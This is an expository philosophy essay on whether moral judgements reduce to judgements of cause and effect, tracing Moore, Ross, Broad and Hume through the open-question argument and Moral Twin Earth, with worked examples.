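# Whether Moral Judgements Reduce to Judgements of Cause and Effect

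## What does it mean to say that moral judgements are judgements of cause and effect?

A moral judgement is a judgement that an act is right or wrong, that someone ought to do something, or that a person or state of affairs is good or bad. A causal judgement is a judgement that one thing causes another, prevents it or makes it more likely. Some moral philosophers have thought that the two are closer than they look, and the most extreme view is that moral thinking is only working out what causes what. On this view, a woman who wonders whether she ought to lie to a sick friend is wondering what effects the lie would have. Opponents reply that she could know every effect and still have to decide which ones are good.

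The idea belongs mainly to the history of utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill that the rightness of an act depends on what it contributes to the happiness of everyone it affects. Some versions of the idea are much stronger than others. Few authors have held the strongest, and an objection that defeats it may not defeat the weaker ones, so it matters which version a given author held.

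### Causes and values

"Aspirin stops headaches" expresses a causal judgement, and so does "rotten meat makes children ill". It is less obvious which later events count as effects of an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes someone who gives a friend a set of steak knives. The pattern on the knives happens to remind the friend of something horrible her husband did, and in her anger she stabs him to death. Most people, and the law, would name the stabbing as the cause of death, not the gift, because the wife's own choice came in between. Yet the gift was a necessary condition of the death, since the husband would have lived had the present been spoons. On the traditional way of counting consequences, that makes the death a consequence of the gift. Anyone who wants to compare the whole outcomes of different acts needs this wider notion of consequence.

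A similar distinction applies to value. A thing's intrinsic value is the value it has in itself, apart from what it leads to. Its instrumental value is the value it has because it brings about something else of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that their needs get met, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. If asked what is good about pleasure, and so on, the person answering eventually has to say "it just is", which means she has reached something she takes to be good in itself. The earlier answers name effects but this last one does not, and the dispute about reducing morality to causes is largely about that last answer.

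Consequentialism is the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its outcome compared with the alternatives. If a man has promised to help a friend move house but would now rather stay at home, a consequentialist considers the effects of his staying, such as the friend's disappointment, the lost afternoon and the damage to trust. The promise itself counts only through such effects. Utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, and Quinton (1973), in *Utilitarian Ethics*, splits it into two principles that a person could accept separately. The consequentialist principle makes the rightness of an act depend on the goodness of its results. The hedonist principle adds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Without some such account of what is good, consequentialism gives no guidance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia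 of Philosophy points out, a theory on which acts are right if they increase the number of goats in Texas also looks only at consequences.

The fact-value gap is the claim that purely factual statements alone never settle what is good or what ought to be done. Suppose a nurse sees that a patient is in pain and concludes that something bad is happening. She will hardly notice a step in the inference, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* she has presupposed that pain is bad, and if David Hume was right to deny that an "ought" follows from an "is", no plain matter of fact entails that presupposition. The gap is only a claim about what facts entail, so it is weaker than the thesis, described in Crisp's *Fact/value distinction* (1998), that no states of affairs in the world are values. Someone can accept the gap and still believe that there are truths about what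 is good.

### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim linking morality to causes is that moral judgement requires causal knowledge. A doctor who wants to do right by a patient has to know which drug cures and which one harms. Someone who thinks promises bind regardless of the consequences still has to know which actions will return a borrowed book to its owner. Almost nobody denies this. Broad (1914) took it as common ground that consequences and motives both matter, and thought people disagreed about whether only consequences bear on the rightness of an act. Even W. D. Ross, one of the best-known critics of utilitarianism, who called it untrue in *Theories about the Ground of Rightness* (Ross, 1939), counted producing as much good as we can among our main responsibilities.

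The practical reduction goes further. It holds that a judgement of duty combines a causal judgement with a separate judgement of which effects are good. When a doctor concludes that she ought to prescribe a certain drug, her conclusion consists only of a prediction (this drug will do more for the patient's health than any alternative) and a valuation (health is better than illness). The model comes from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* (Moore, 1903), in which the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore analysed "good as a means" into a judgement that a thing will have a certain effect and a judgement that the effect is good in itself. He then treated questions of duty along the same lines. The practical reduction is a substantive thesis, since it rules out any duty that rests on a past promise alone. But it preserves the fact-value gap, because the moral content of the whole judgement comes from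 the valuation, which is separate from the causal part.

On the full reduction, every moral judgement is a causal judgement, including the judgement of which effects are good. A defender might propose, for instance, that to call health good is to predict that anyone who knows the facts will approve of it. The fact-value gap is a direct obstacle to this thesis, so a defender has to deny the gap or show how to bridge it.

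On Quinton's account, the classic utilitarians came close to the full reduction. He reports that they took moral judgements for statements of ordinary natural fact, and judgements of obligation for rather complicated "causal propositions". But these propositions rest on what he describes as introspective reports of pleasure and pain, and a report that one is in pain describes an experience, not a causal relation. The foundation of the system is therefore factual but not causal. The full reduction would also require that the goodness of pleasure consist in something pleasure does, such as making people seek more of it, and Quinton does not attribute that view to them.

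### What "right" means and what makes an act right

Each of these claims is ambiguous, because it could be about the meaning of moral words or about what makes acts right. The word "dangerous", for example, means roughly "likely to cause harm". A rusted cable may make a particular bridge dangerous, but "dangerous" does not mean "having a rusted cable". Similarly, the meaning of "right", which is what we say about an act when we call it right, differs from the ground of rightness, which is what makes the act right.

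Ross drew the distinction in terms of the "essence" and the ground of rightness, and remarked that Bentham's example shows how easily one can miss it. One reason it is easy to miss is that a philosopher who believes that "right" means "productive of the greatest happiness" will approve and condemn the same acts as one who believes only that producing the greatest happiness is what makes acts right.

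The arguments differ greatly depending on whether the theory is about what "right" means or about the ground of rightness, that is, what makes acts right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes, in setting out Moore's best-known argument, that "It maximizes pleasure, but is it right?" is a sensible question. If "right" meant "pleasure-maximizing", the question would be as idle as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. This is awkward for a theory of meaning but not for a theory of ground, whose defenders can agree that the question is sensible and answer yes. However, if they hold that rightness and the production of good are two things that always go together, they have to explain how we know this, whereas a theory of meaning would make the connection true by definition. Ross could think of only three ways we might know it: we see it directly, we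 deduce it, or we establish it by going through cases.

The distinction also means that consequentialism does not by itself show how people make moral judgements. Most consequentialists offer a standard that right acts meet, and do not expect anyone to calculate effects before judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this standard to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although golfers do not compute forces while planning a shot. Bentham did not expect people to perform his calculation before every moral judgement. One can therefore hold that effects alone make acts right while accepting that people often call an act right by applying a rule they learned as children, without thinking about effects.

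### The verdict as a formula

Acts rarely have only one possible outcome, and consequentialists who take this into account weigh each outcome by its probability. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the result in the notation of decision theory. In slightly simplified symbols, the value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × v(o)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability that outcome o follows if the agent does a, and v(o) is the value of that outcome. The right act is the one with the highest V.

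In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a bus ticket for a runaway teenager who wants to go home, and the bus crashes. Suppose a safe return has a value of 10, a fatal crash has a value of −10,000, and one such journey in 10,000 ends in a fatal crash. The value of buying the ticket is then 0.9999 × 10 + 0.0001 × (−10,000) = 8.999. If leaving him on the street has a value of 0, Alice ought to buy the ticket, and by the formula she acted rightly even though the bus crashed. Some consequentialists judge by actual results instead, and say that Alice did wrong but deserves no blame.

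P comes from causal knowledge, which must be knowledge of what the act produces and not merely of what tends to accompany it. A good result on a medical test indicates good health, but a patient who bribes the laboratory for a good result will be no healthier. No amount of work on P will supply v. The figure of −10,000 for a death, for example, did not come from the accident statistics. Card and Smith call the evaluation function perhaps the most vexing part of consequentialism because, even with perfect knowledge of how the universe would unfold after each possible act, one would still need some way of ranking the results. They list the weight a person gives to the distant future as a further matter for disagreement. That weight belongs with v, since two people may foresee the same events in the year 2300 and care about them to different degrees.

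### One table and two rankings

A health ministry can afford only one of two policies for a group of ten people who are alike in every relevant way. The effects are certain, so every probability is 1 and we only need to fill in the values. The figures are years of life gained.

| | Persons 1 and 2 | Persons 3 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 30 each | 5 each | 100 |
| Policy B | 9 each | 9 each | 90 |

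Ruth and Daniel both accept the table. Ruth adds up the years gained, gets 100 for policy A and 90 for policy B, and prefers A. Daniel gives more weight to the first years a person gains than to later ones, for example by taking the square root of each person's gain before adding. Policy A then scores 2 × √30 + 8 × √5, or about 28.8, and policy B scores 10 × √9, or 30, so he prefers B. Neither has made a mistake about the arithmetic or the causal facts.

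If moral judgement merely needs causal knowledge, there is little to say about Ruth and Daniel's quarrel. Both needed the table, and new information could still change their minds. If policy A turned out to have only an 80 per cent chance of working and otherwise did nothing, its expected total would fall to 80, and Ruth would join Daniel in preferring B without their having agreed about anything else.

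The causal question is settled, yet Ruth and Daniel still disagree about what the ministry ought to do, so on the practical reduction they must disagree about value. But this conclusion depends on why Daniel takes square roots. He may believe that the thirtieth extra year brings a person less happiness than the first. That is a causal belief, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traditional hedonistic utilitarians often give this kind of reason for preferring an even spread. In that case the table lacks a column for happiness, and filling it in might change Ruth's mind. But if Daniel thinks an equal distribution is better in itself, no extra column will resolve the disagreement. The practical reduction does not settle whether one of them must then be mistaken. Moore thought that judgements of intrinsic value are true or false like any others. J. J. C. Smart, a later utilitarian,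 allowed in *Utilitarianism* (Smart, 1973) that clear-headed people could disagree about ultimate moral preferences.

On the full reduction, there is no separate question of value for Ruth and Daniel to disagree about, so their disagreement needs another explanation. Either the table omits a causal fact that would decide the matter, or they mean different things by "better". If "better" means "would win the approval of every informed person", they are making rival predictions about informed people, and a psychologist could in principle find out who is right. If it means "wins my approval", both of them speak truly and they never contradicted each other. Ross objected to theories of this kind because that result puts an end to ethical discussion. The first definition preserves the disagreement but makes it a question for psychology, and Daniel may well feel that he was not arguing about what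 a survey of informed people would find.

Ruth and Daniel both rank the policies by their consequences, whereas Immanuel Kant held that a good will, one that acts from respect for the moral law, is good in itself and not because of what it achieves. Some philosophers add that such a will is also coherent, meaning that the person's acts, policies and ends fit with one another and with what other people will.

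## How did Moore turn questions of duty into questions about causes?

The practical reduction comes from Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). In the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore distinguished two kinds of ethical judgement. In the fifth, *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, he argued that a person's duty is always the act that will cause the most good. He thought he could prove this, and he thought it implied that nobody has ever had a good reason to believe that a particular act is a duty.

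### Two kinds of ethical judgement

Moore thought much of the disagreement in ethics came from confusing claims about what is good in itself with claims about what is good as a means, which need different kinds of support. If friendship is good in itself, it is good in itself wherever it occurs. But exercise does good only in the right circumstances, and a man with a broken ankle should avoid it. Judgements about means are therefore generalisations at best, and Moore expected many of them to hold in one period of history and fail in another.

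Judgements about what someone ought to do are partly about means, and Moore thought them harder to establish than scientific laws. A chemist who wants to know whether an acid dissolves a metal can stop at a single effect. A woman who wants to know whether she ought to emigrate has to consider the effects of the effects, as far ahead as she can see, and compare them with the effects of everything else she could do. She also has to know how good all these effects are.

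In the fifth chapter, Moore claimed that every judgement about how to act comes down to saying, "This is a cause of that good thing." To say that murder is always wrong, for example, is to say that murder never causes as much good as avoiding it would. He concluded that the end always justifies the means, because nothing else could justify them, and that no moral law is self-evident. He knew that both conclusions went against prevailing opinion. A woman may feel certain that lying is wrong, but on Moore's account her certainty is about the effects of lying, and a study of those effects could prove her mistaken.

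The formula slightly oversimplifies Moore's view. He allowed that an act may have value in itself, and he counted that value in the total along with the value of its effects. Someone who says that justice must be done though the heavens fall may therefore be right, but only if doing justice adds more value than the fall of the heavens destroys.

### The argument from unique value

Moore described the link between duty and the greatest good as "demonstrably certain". His demonstration runs as follows:

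1. To say that an act is someone's absolute duty is to say that doing it is unique in value.
2. The act cannot be the only valuable thing in the world, since every other dutiful act would have to be the only valuable thing as well.
3. It cannot be the most valuable thing in the world either, since every dutiful act would then be the best thing there is.
4. So it can be unique only in the sense that the whole world will be better if the agent does it than if she does anything else.

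An act's effects may have value too, so the act's own value alone does not determine whether the world will be better for it. Moore concluded that a duty can only be the act that will cause more good to exist than any possible alternative. An act is right, meaning permissible, if it will cause no less good than any alternative.

A duty is obviously unique in the sense that it is the one act the agent is bound to do. In his first step, Moore took this to be uniqueness of value, but he gave no argument for it. Suppose Clara owes £100 to a rich man who will lose it at cards, while the local hospital badly needs money. She says, "It would be better if the hospital had it, but I owe it to him." Moore held that "it would have been better not to do this" is obviously equivalent to "this ought not to have been done", so he has to say that Clara has contradicted herself. She may be wrong about what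 to do with the money, but she does not seem to have contradicted herself. If she has not, Moore's first step already contains the conclusion he wanted to prove.

Moore had tried to rule out this reply in the earlier chapter. He argued that anyone who denies that consequences matter is in fact judging their value and finding it small compared with the value of the act. That may be true of someone who thinks the consequences trivial, but Clara thinks that the hospital's need is great and that it has no bearing on whom she owes. Her view counts as a judgement of comparative value only if we already assume that every judgement of duty does.

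### What Moore left outside the reduction

The formula includes a judgement that the thing caused is good, and Moore thought that nobody could infer this judgement from anything else. He called such judgements self-evident, meaning that they are true without any further proposition making them true, not that they are obvious. Moore was sure, for example, that pleasure is not the only good thing. His intuition was his reason for saying so, but it did not make the statement true, and he admitted that he might be wrong.

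Moore therefore opposed the full reduction. He spent much of the book defending the thesis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "the autonomy of ethics", most famously with the open-question argument.

Moore thought, though, that some rules could be defended while assuming very little about what is good in itself. Respecting property and keeping promises help to preserve civilised society, which is necessary for almost anything that anyone has held to be good in itself. People who disagree deeply about what is good can therefore accept the same causal argument for these rules. He did not think this was true of the rules of chastity. The usual defence of those rules relied on sentiments such as jealousy, which a civilised society might lack. To defend the rules for such a society, people would first have to settle what is good and bad in itself.

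### An infinite future

Under Moore's definition of duty, nobody can show that an act is a duty. To prove that Clara ought to repay the £100, one would have to know every event that the repayment will affect "throughout an infinite future", the value of each, and how they combine with the rest of the universe. One would also need the same knowledge about every other act open to her. Moore accepted that we therefore never have any reason to suppose that an action is our duty.

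Considering only the acts that Clara has thought of would not help either. We say that people fail in their duty by not thinking of what they might have done, so an act can be possible, in the sense that matters for duty, even if the agent never thinks of it. Moore therefore gave up on finding duties and proposed a more modest task. Ethics might show which of the few alternatives people are likely to consider will produce the best results. That alternative might still fall short of duty, but it would probably be better than what the person would otherwise have done.

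Even this comparison must include effects beyond the period we can foresee. Let N be how much more value the first act produces than the second over that period, and F the same difference over all the time after it. The first act is better if N + F is greater than zero. If N is 10 and F is −500, the second act is better, even though N favours the first. Moore thought that a rational choice needs some reason to believe that F will not usually change which act is better, and that nobody had yet supplied one. Until someone did, he wrote, there was no sufficient reason for considering any action more right or more wrong than another.

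Moore sketched a possible reason to think that an act's distant effects matter little. He argued that the effects spread out and weaken over time, while events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same anyway. Most things that are very good or very bad are prominent and local, so after a century or so it may make little difference which act someone chose. This is plausible for a decision to repaint a kitchen, but much less so for anything that affects who is born. Two people who meet because one of them missed a train may have thousands of descendants, whose effects on the world need not fade.

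A consequentialist who judges by expected value might also reply that if F is as likely to be +500 as −500, the two possibilities cancel and the expected value of N + F is 10. But this treats ignorance of F as if it were knowledge that good and bad surprises are equally likely. Moore refused to do that, and held that our "utter ignorance of the far future" does not entitle us to say even that the act with the better foreseeable results is probably right.

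Moore thought that if we grant the assumption about the future, we can defend most of the familiar moral rules as generally useful. He compared them to an engineer's prediction that a bridge will bear a certain load, which is probable but never certain. Yet his advice was surprisingly strict, since he held that a person ought never to break a useful rule. He accepted that breaking one must sometimes do more good, but she can never know that hers is such a case, and she will probably be biased by wanting something that the breach would bring. This "ought" does not fit his own definition of duty as whatever will actually cause the most good. Under that definition, someone in an exceptional case has a duty to break the rule, whether or not she can know it. Moore's advice makes sense only if "she ought never to break the rule" means something like "she is most likely to do right by never breaking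 it".

### A definition becomes an axiom

In *Ethics* (1912), Moore summed up his theory in two propositions, which he repeated at the start of the chapter *Results the Test of Right and Wrong*. The first is that the rightness of an act always depends on its total consequences. The second is that the same comparison always has the same answer. If someone is right to choose total consequences A over total consequences B, then anyone who faces a choice between consequences exactly like these would be right to choose the ones like A.

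These propositions do not define "right". Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, considered this version more plausible than the one in *Principia*. He read Moore as now holding that we see immediately that right acts and acts with the best results are the same acts, and that no proof of this is possible. On the new version, Clara is mistaken when she says that she owes the money to the rich man although the hospital would make better use of it, but she no longer contradicts herself. However, Moore has given up the demonstration, and has no argument to offer someone who does not find the connection self-evident.

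The second proposition shows how much Moore was asking people to accept. If the acts available to an agent would have exactly the same total consequences whether or not she had made a promise, then on Moore's view the promise makes no difference to what she ought to do.

### Broad on where consequences begin

Two years later, Broad, in *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics*, examined *Ethics* alongside a similar theory of Bertrand Russell's. Moore made rightness depend on an act's actual effects, while Russell made it depend on the effects that the agent's evidence makes probable. Moore therefore has to say that Alice did wrong in buying the bus ticket. But he treated blame as a separate act with its own effects, so it may still be wrong to blame her.

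Broad found Moore's point about blame plausible, but denied that it could explain what we mean by saying that someone did what she believed was right. A prisoner would be right to praise a cruel despot who enjoys flattery if this saved a friend's life, even though the despot may know that his own acts are wrong.

Broad argued against Russell that "the act that will probably have the best results" does not identify a particular act. Suppose one act's most likely result has a probability of 0.5 and a value of 10, while another's has a probability of 0.8 and a value of 6. The first result is better, but the second is more probable. Multiplying probability by value gives 5 for the first act and 4.8 for the second, but Broad saw no reason to think that the product measures anything real. His doubt also applies to the formula V(a), which is a sum of such products.

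Broad's main objection was that Moore and Russell both ignored everything in the history of the universe before the moment of decision, and everything after it that was not a consequence of the act. He considered both exclusions arbitrary, and he used Moore's own principle of organic unities to show why they matter. According to this principle, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. An act with better consequences may therefore make the history of the universe as a whole worse.

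Suppose a man can either visit his sick aunt out of affection or send her a large cheque to humiliate her, and the cheque would have slightly better effects. His motive comes before the act, so a comparison of consequences leaves it out. Broad included it by calling an act objectively right if the total value of the universe, past, present and future, will be at least as great as if the agent had done anything else. A good motive can then outweigh moderately bad effects, as Broad thought it might have done when Pitt paid for the early stages of the revolutionary war with loans, but not effects as bad as those of Torquemada's persecutions.

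This is a better objection to *Ethics* than to *Principia*, where Moore had already required us to know how the effects of an act would combine with everything else in the universe. The objection still weakens the connection between duty and causes, because on Broad's definition, to judge an act right is to judge value that lies partly in things the act does not cause.

Ross argued in a later lecture, *The General Nature of What Is Right*, that nobody can produce a motive by choosing to have it. The nephew can decide to visit his aunt, and over the years he can try to become fonder of her, but he cannot decide to feel affection this afternoon. If duty covers only what a person can choose to do now, it cannot include a motive.

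### Ross's case against causal theories

Broad still made rightness depend wholly on value, but Ross did not. In *Theories about the Ground of Rightness*, he distinguished theories that say an act is right because someone approves of it from what he called causal theories, which say it is right because of what it produces. His first example was hedonism, the view that acts are right because they produce pleasure. He then turned to the assumption behind it, that only producing good makes acts right. Moore shared that assumption, although he rejected hedonism. Ross acknowledged that "good" remains an ethical notion in such theories, so he was not accusing Moore of reducing moral judgements entirely to judgements of cause and effect.

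Ross did not think that anyone, on reflection, uses "right" to mean "productive of the best possible consequences", or "optimific". This rules out the definition in *Principia*, but not the claim that being optimific is what makes acts right. Ross asked how anyone could know that claim to be true. He knew of no attempt to deduce it. To establish it by induction, someone would have to trace the effects of a wide variety of right acts on everyone, into an unending future, and Moore had already said that nobody could do this for even one act. Even if every right act were optimific, that would not show that it was right for that reason, just as every animal with a heart may have kidneys without having them because it has a heart.

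The remaining possibility is that acts that produce the most good are self-evidently right. Ross tested this with a promise. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom you have promised nothing, and that all the other consequences are equal in value. Ross did not believe that we can measure good so precisely, only that there is some definite amount of it that we can suppose. If acts that produce the most good are self-evidently right, it should be self-evident that you ought to break the promise. Ross thought that hardly anyone who considered the case would say so, and that only a much greater difference in value would justify breaking it.

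Ross thought it was sometimes right to break a promise. If he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by staying away, he would stay away. Moore can explain this by saying that preventing the accident does more good. Ross explains it by saying that he has two "prima facie duties", one to keep the promise and a weightier one to relieve distress. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act that makes it a duty unless some other feature matters more. Ross's list includes making up for wrongs one has done, gratitude for services received, justice, not harming others and doing good to them. A promise still counts when something else outweighs it, so a decent person who breaks one feels some compunction and tries to make it up to her friend.

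Both explanations fit the accident, but they differ when keeping a promise would do exactly as much good as helping a stranger. Moore's theory makes either act permissible, whereas Ross had no doubt that he should keep the promise. He thought Moore's theory reduced other people to possible beneficiaries, when they may also be one's creditors, friends or children.

Ross's argument relies more on promises than on his other examples. He also objected that, by Moore's reasoning, how a given amount of happiness is distributed makes no difference, and we ought to enlarge a population whenever doing so slightly raises total happiness, even if each member becomes less happy. But he conceded that one could treat a good distribution as a further good, and he was inclined to do so. Moore's theory would then need only a longer list of goods.

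### Whether trust is one of the effects

The obvious reply is that Ross has left some effects of breaking the promise out of the sum. A reference entry on him, *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)*, retells the case with farmers. Ted has promised to help Ed with his harvest, then finds that he could do one unit more good by helping Belinda with hers. But Ed may have turned away other workers because he was relying on Ted, and if Ted breaks his promise, the neighbours may hear of it and trust one another a little less. Moore himself defended promise-keeping on the ground that it makes cooperation easier. If the damage to trust and to Ed's plans comes to 50 units, helping Belinda yields only 951 units of good, compared with 1,000 for helping Ed, and the consequentialist can agree with everyone else that Ted should keep his word.

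Ross had allowed for this by stipulating that the other consequences are equal. If breaking the promise does 50 units of damage to trust, we need only suppose that Belinda's harvest is worth 1,051. Helping her is then better by one unit even after the damage, and Moore's theory again implies that Ted should break his promise. However much harm breaking a promise does, there will be cases in which the gain only just exceeds it. Ross thought that Ted would still be bound in those cases, because Ed's claim on him comes "solely from the fact that a promise has been made", although large benefits can strengthen that claim and great harm can override it.

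Consequentialists have a reply to this too, and Ross stated it for them. On this account, people found long ago that keeping promises does good, came to call it right for that reason, and then forgot the reason. That would explain why we feel bound even in an artificial case without the usual benefits. Ross called this "a fair answer" to the complaint that ordinary people do not think about consequences when they keep their word. His own test was whether, on reflection, we believe that keeping a promise is right because of the good it does or because it is the keeping of a promise. He was confident of the second answer, but admitted that he could not prove it to anyone who disagreed and could only ask them to think again. Moore was in the same position with his own axiom. The harvest case does at least show that Moore's axiom has an implication most people are unwilling to accept, and that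 adding trust to the calculation does not remove it.

As Ross reports in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, the Oxford philosopher H. W. B. Joseph accepted Moore's account of most duties but agreed with Ross that it fails for promises. Still, Joseph could not believe that an act is obligatory unless something about it is good, so he looked for the goodness in the motive. On this suggestion, Ted ought to help Ed because he would be acting from a sense of duty, which is a good motive. Ross replied that a sense of duty is the thought that one ought to do a certain act, so Ted must already have some other reason to think that he ought to help Ed. Later in the same book Joseph conceded that when someone acts from a sense of duty alone, the motive cannot make the act a duty.

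## Why do causal facts alone not seem to settle what is good?

Moore and Ross disagreed about whether producing the most good is what makes an act right, but both denied that anyone could discover what is good just by studying causes and effects. The classic arguments for this view are much older. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume argued that we cannot tell right from wrong by reason alone.

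### The sapling and the oak

Hume thought that reason can guide action in only two ways. We can use it to learn that something we would want exists, and to discover causes and effects so that we know how to get it. Suppose a man sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly thinks it is delicious, and then tries to reach it in the wrong way. He has made a mistake of each kind, but nobody thinks the worse of his character. Hume inferred that such mistakes cannot be the source of all immorality. He was surely right, since a poisoner may know exactly what arsenic does. But a defender of the full reduction can accept this. The defender claims that when the rest of us judge the poisoner, we make a causal judgement, and the fruit example has no bearing on that claim.

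Hume's better-known example, about trees, was aimed at philosophers who believed in natural and eternal differences between good and evil. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* says one of them argued that humans know these differences by reason because God made them in his own likeness. Hume replied that if reason discovers right and wrong by comparing things, then right and wrong must consist in relations between things. But a sapling may grow from an oak's acorn, overtop the oak and kill it. Hume asked what relation is missing here that we would find if a child murdered a parent. In both cases, one thing produces another, which then destroys it. Nobody blames the sapling, so he concluded that we do not recognise the child's guilt merely by recognising these relations.

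The obvious reply is that the child chose to kill and the sapling did not. Hume answered that the choice is only the cause of the killing, just as the laws of matter and motion cause the sapling to destroy its parent tree, and that the relations between parent and offspring are the same in both cases.

This answer works against someone who thinks the guilt lies in the relation between parent and offspring, but not against someone who thinks moral judgements are causal judgements, because how a killing came about is itself a causal matter. The child planned the killing and would have stopped if he had cared more for his father, and neither is true of the sapling. So Hume has not found two cases that differ morally but match in every causal respect, and people who believe in a gap between causal facts and value need not expect to find any. Moore, for example, held that exactly similar consequences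 always deserve the same preference, yet he denied that anyone could deduce their value from a description of them. The reductionist still has to explain why it matters morally that the child had a plan, when it does not matter whether he used poison or an axe.

Hume thought that incest among animals was a closer parallel, since animals have appetites and wills. People say that animals commit it innocently because they lack the reason to see that it is wrong. Hume called this circular, because the act must already be wrong before anyone can see that it is. But the explanation is circular only if it appeals to the animal's ignorance of right and wrong. If we excuse a cat for tormenting a mouse because it does not know that the mouse suffers, we appeal to its ignorance of an effect, which is not circular.

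Hume's last argument covers motives as well. He says that a reader who examines a wilful murder from every side will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but will not find the vice as a further fact until he looks into himself and finds a feeling of disapproval. Pointing to the murderer's intention does not answer Hume, because he has already counted it. However, a doctor who lists a fever, a cough and an inflamed lung will not find pneumonia as a further item either, because pneumonia consists in facts of that sort. The wrongness of a murder might also consist in some of the facts on Hume's list.

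Hume denied that we infer a character's virtue from the fact that it pleases us. To feel the right kind of pleasure is already to approve. On this view a moral judgement is a feeling that has a cause, and the person who makes it need not be thinking about causes. Hume also wrote that when we call an act vicious, we mean only that our nature makes us feel blame when we contemplate it, which can sound like a full reduction to cause and effect. Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, rejects a common reading of this kind. According to Putnam, Hume thought that impartial and well-informed people approve of whatever is good, but never said that this is what "good" means.

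### From "is" to "ought"

At the end of the section, Hume observed that other writers make statements about God or human affairs that all use "is" or "is not", and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". He said that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should explain how they can deduce it from entirely different relations.

Suppose someone argues, "The lie will make her miserable, so he ought not to tell it." We can make the argument valid by adding the premise that one ought not to make people miserable, but that premise contains an "ought". Defenders of the practical reduction accept this, since the added premise plays the same role as their separate judgement about which effects are good or bad.

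The observation is less damaging to the full reduction than it may seem. Nobody can deduce from the premise that a glass contains H2O that it contains water by logic alone. One also needs to know that water is H2O, which chemists had to discover, and yet water is nothing over and above H2O. If Hume is right, causal facts entail no moral conclusion unless we add a statement that connects the two. A defender of the full reduction can agree and offer such a statement, for example that to be good is to be what informed people would approve of. Moore meant his open-question argument to rule out all such definitions.

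### Moore's open question

The argument is in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, and in outline it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some other expression, N.
2. Then to ask whether something that is N is good is only to ask whether something that is N is N.
3. But people who understand the words can seriously wonder whether something that is N is good, and nobody can seriously wonder whether it is N.
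4. So "good" does not mean N.

Moore considered the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". It has some appeal, since a smoker who wants a cigarette may wish that he did not. But if the definition were correct, to ask whether it is good to desire to desire health would be to ask whether we desire to desire to desire to desire health, and Moore thought that nobody who asks the first question has anything so complicated in mind. He allowed that whatever we desire to desire may in fact be good, and denied only that "good" means this. The same argument works against a causal definition. A woman who learns that every informed person would approve of a policy can still ask whether the policy is good, even if she decides that it must be.

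Critics object that the third step assumes what Moore had to prove, because anyone who accepts the definition will say that the question is closed. Moore replied that "pleasure is good" looks nothing like "a bachelor is an unmarried man". But a correct definition can come as a surprise. A child who can pick out circles may never have noticed that every point on a circle is equally far from its centre. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore's defenders answer that people who accept a correct definition come to see, sooner or later, that it only explains the word. The child will come to see this about circles, but someone who becomes convinced that only pleasure is good will go on thinking she has learned something about pleasure. This seems right about the definitions philosophers have offered so far, which gives some reason, though no proof, to expect that the next one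 will fail too.

Bertrand Russell used Moore's own argument against him. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore held that "one ought to do this" means "this will produce the most good possible". Russell pointed out in 1904 that when we say people ought to do what will produce the most good, we are not merely saying that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this quickly persuaded Moore, and in *Ethics* he treated "ought" as a notion distinct from "good". The practical reduction survives Russell's objection if it is a claim about what makes acts right, not about what "right" means.

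### Water and Moral Twin Earth

Since the 1970s, many critics have objected that Moore failed to distinguish words and concepts from the properties they stand for. "Water" and "H2O" name the same property even though they differ in meaning, and before chemists analysed water, one could seriously ask whether it was H2O. Likewise, "good" and "pleasant" might differ in meaning but name the same property. If so, Moore refuted some theories about what "good" means, but a causal theory of what goodness is could still be true.

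Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that the comparison between goodness and water fails. Water is, roughly, whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, and chemists discovered that this is H2O. Parfit thought that we don't understand goodness as whatever explains something else, so scientists have no similar discovery to make about it.

Levy explains in *Moore on Twin Earth* that Richard Boyd, an American defender of moral realism, relied on a causal theory of reference to identify moral properties. On this theory, a moral word refers, roughly, to the property that causally regulates how people use it. This would suit the full reduction well, since we could discover what goodness is by finding out which property causally regulates our use of "good".

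Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with a thought experiment. Suppose that on Earth the property that regulates the use of "right" has to do with good consequences. On another planet, Moral Twin Earth, people use the word to guide and criticise conduct as we do, but a property of the kind Kantians favour regulates their use of it. A visitor from Earth says it would be right to break a certain promise because more people would benefit, and her host says it would not be right. On Boyd's theory, they are talking about different properties and may both be telling the truth. Horgan and Timmons expect us to think that they disagree.

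The Moral Twin Earth case is modelled on an older one about water, in which another planet's lakes contain a different liquid that its people also call "water". If we say "water is H2O" and they say "water is not H2O", nobody thinks there is a real dispute. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) takes the contrast with the moral case, where the dispute does seem real, as strong evidence that moral words do not work like "water". Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, extends the argument to any naturalist theory that makes the reference of moral words definite enough. If the argument succeeds, every such theory implies that moral facts can differ between worlds whose relevant natural facts are the same, which contradicts the view that natural facts entail moral facts.

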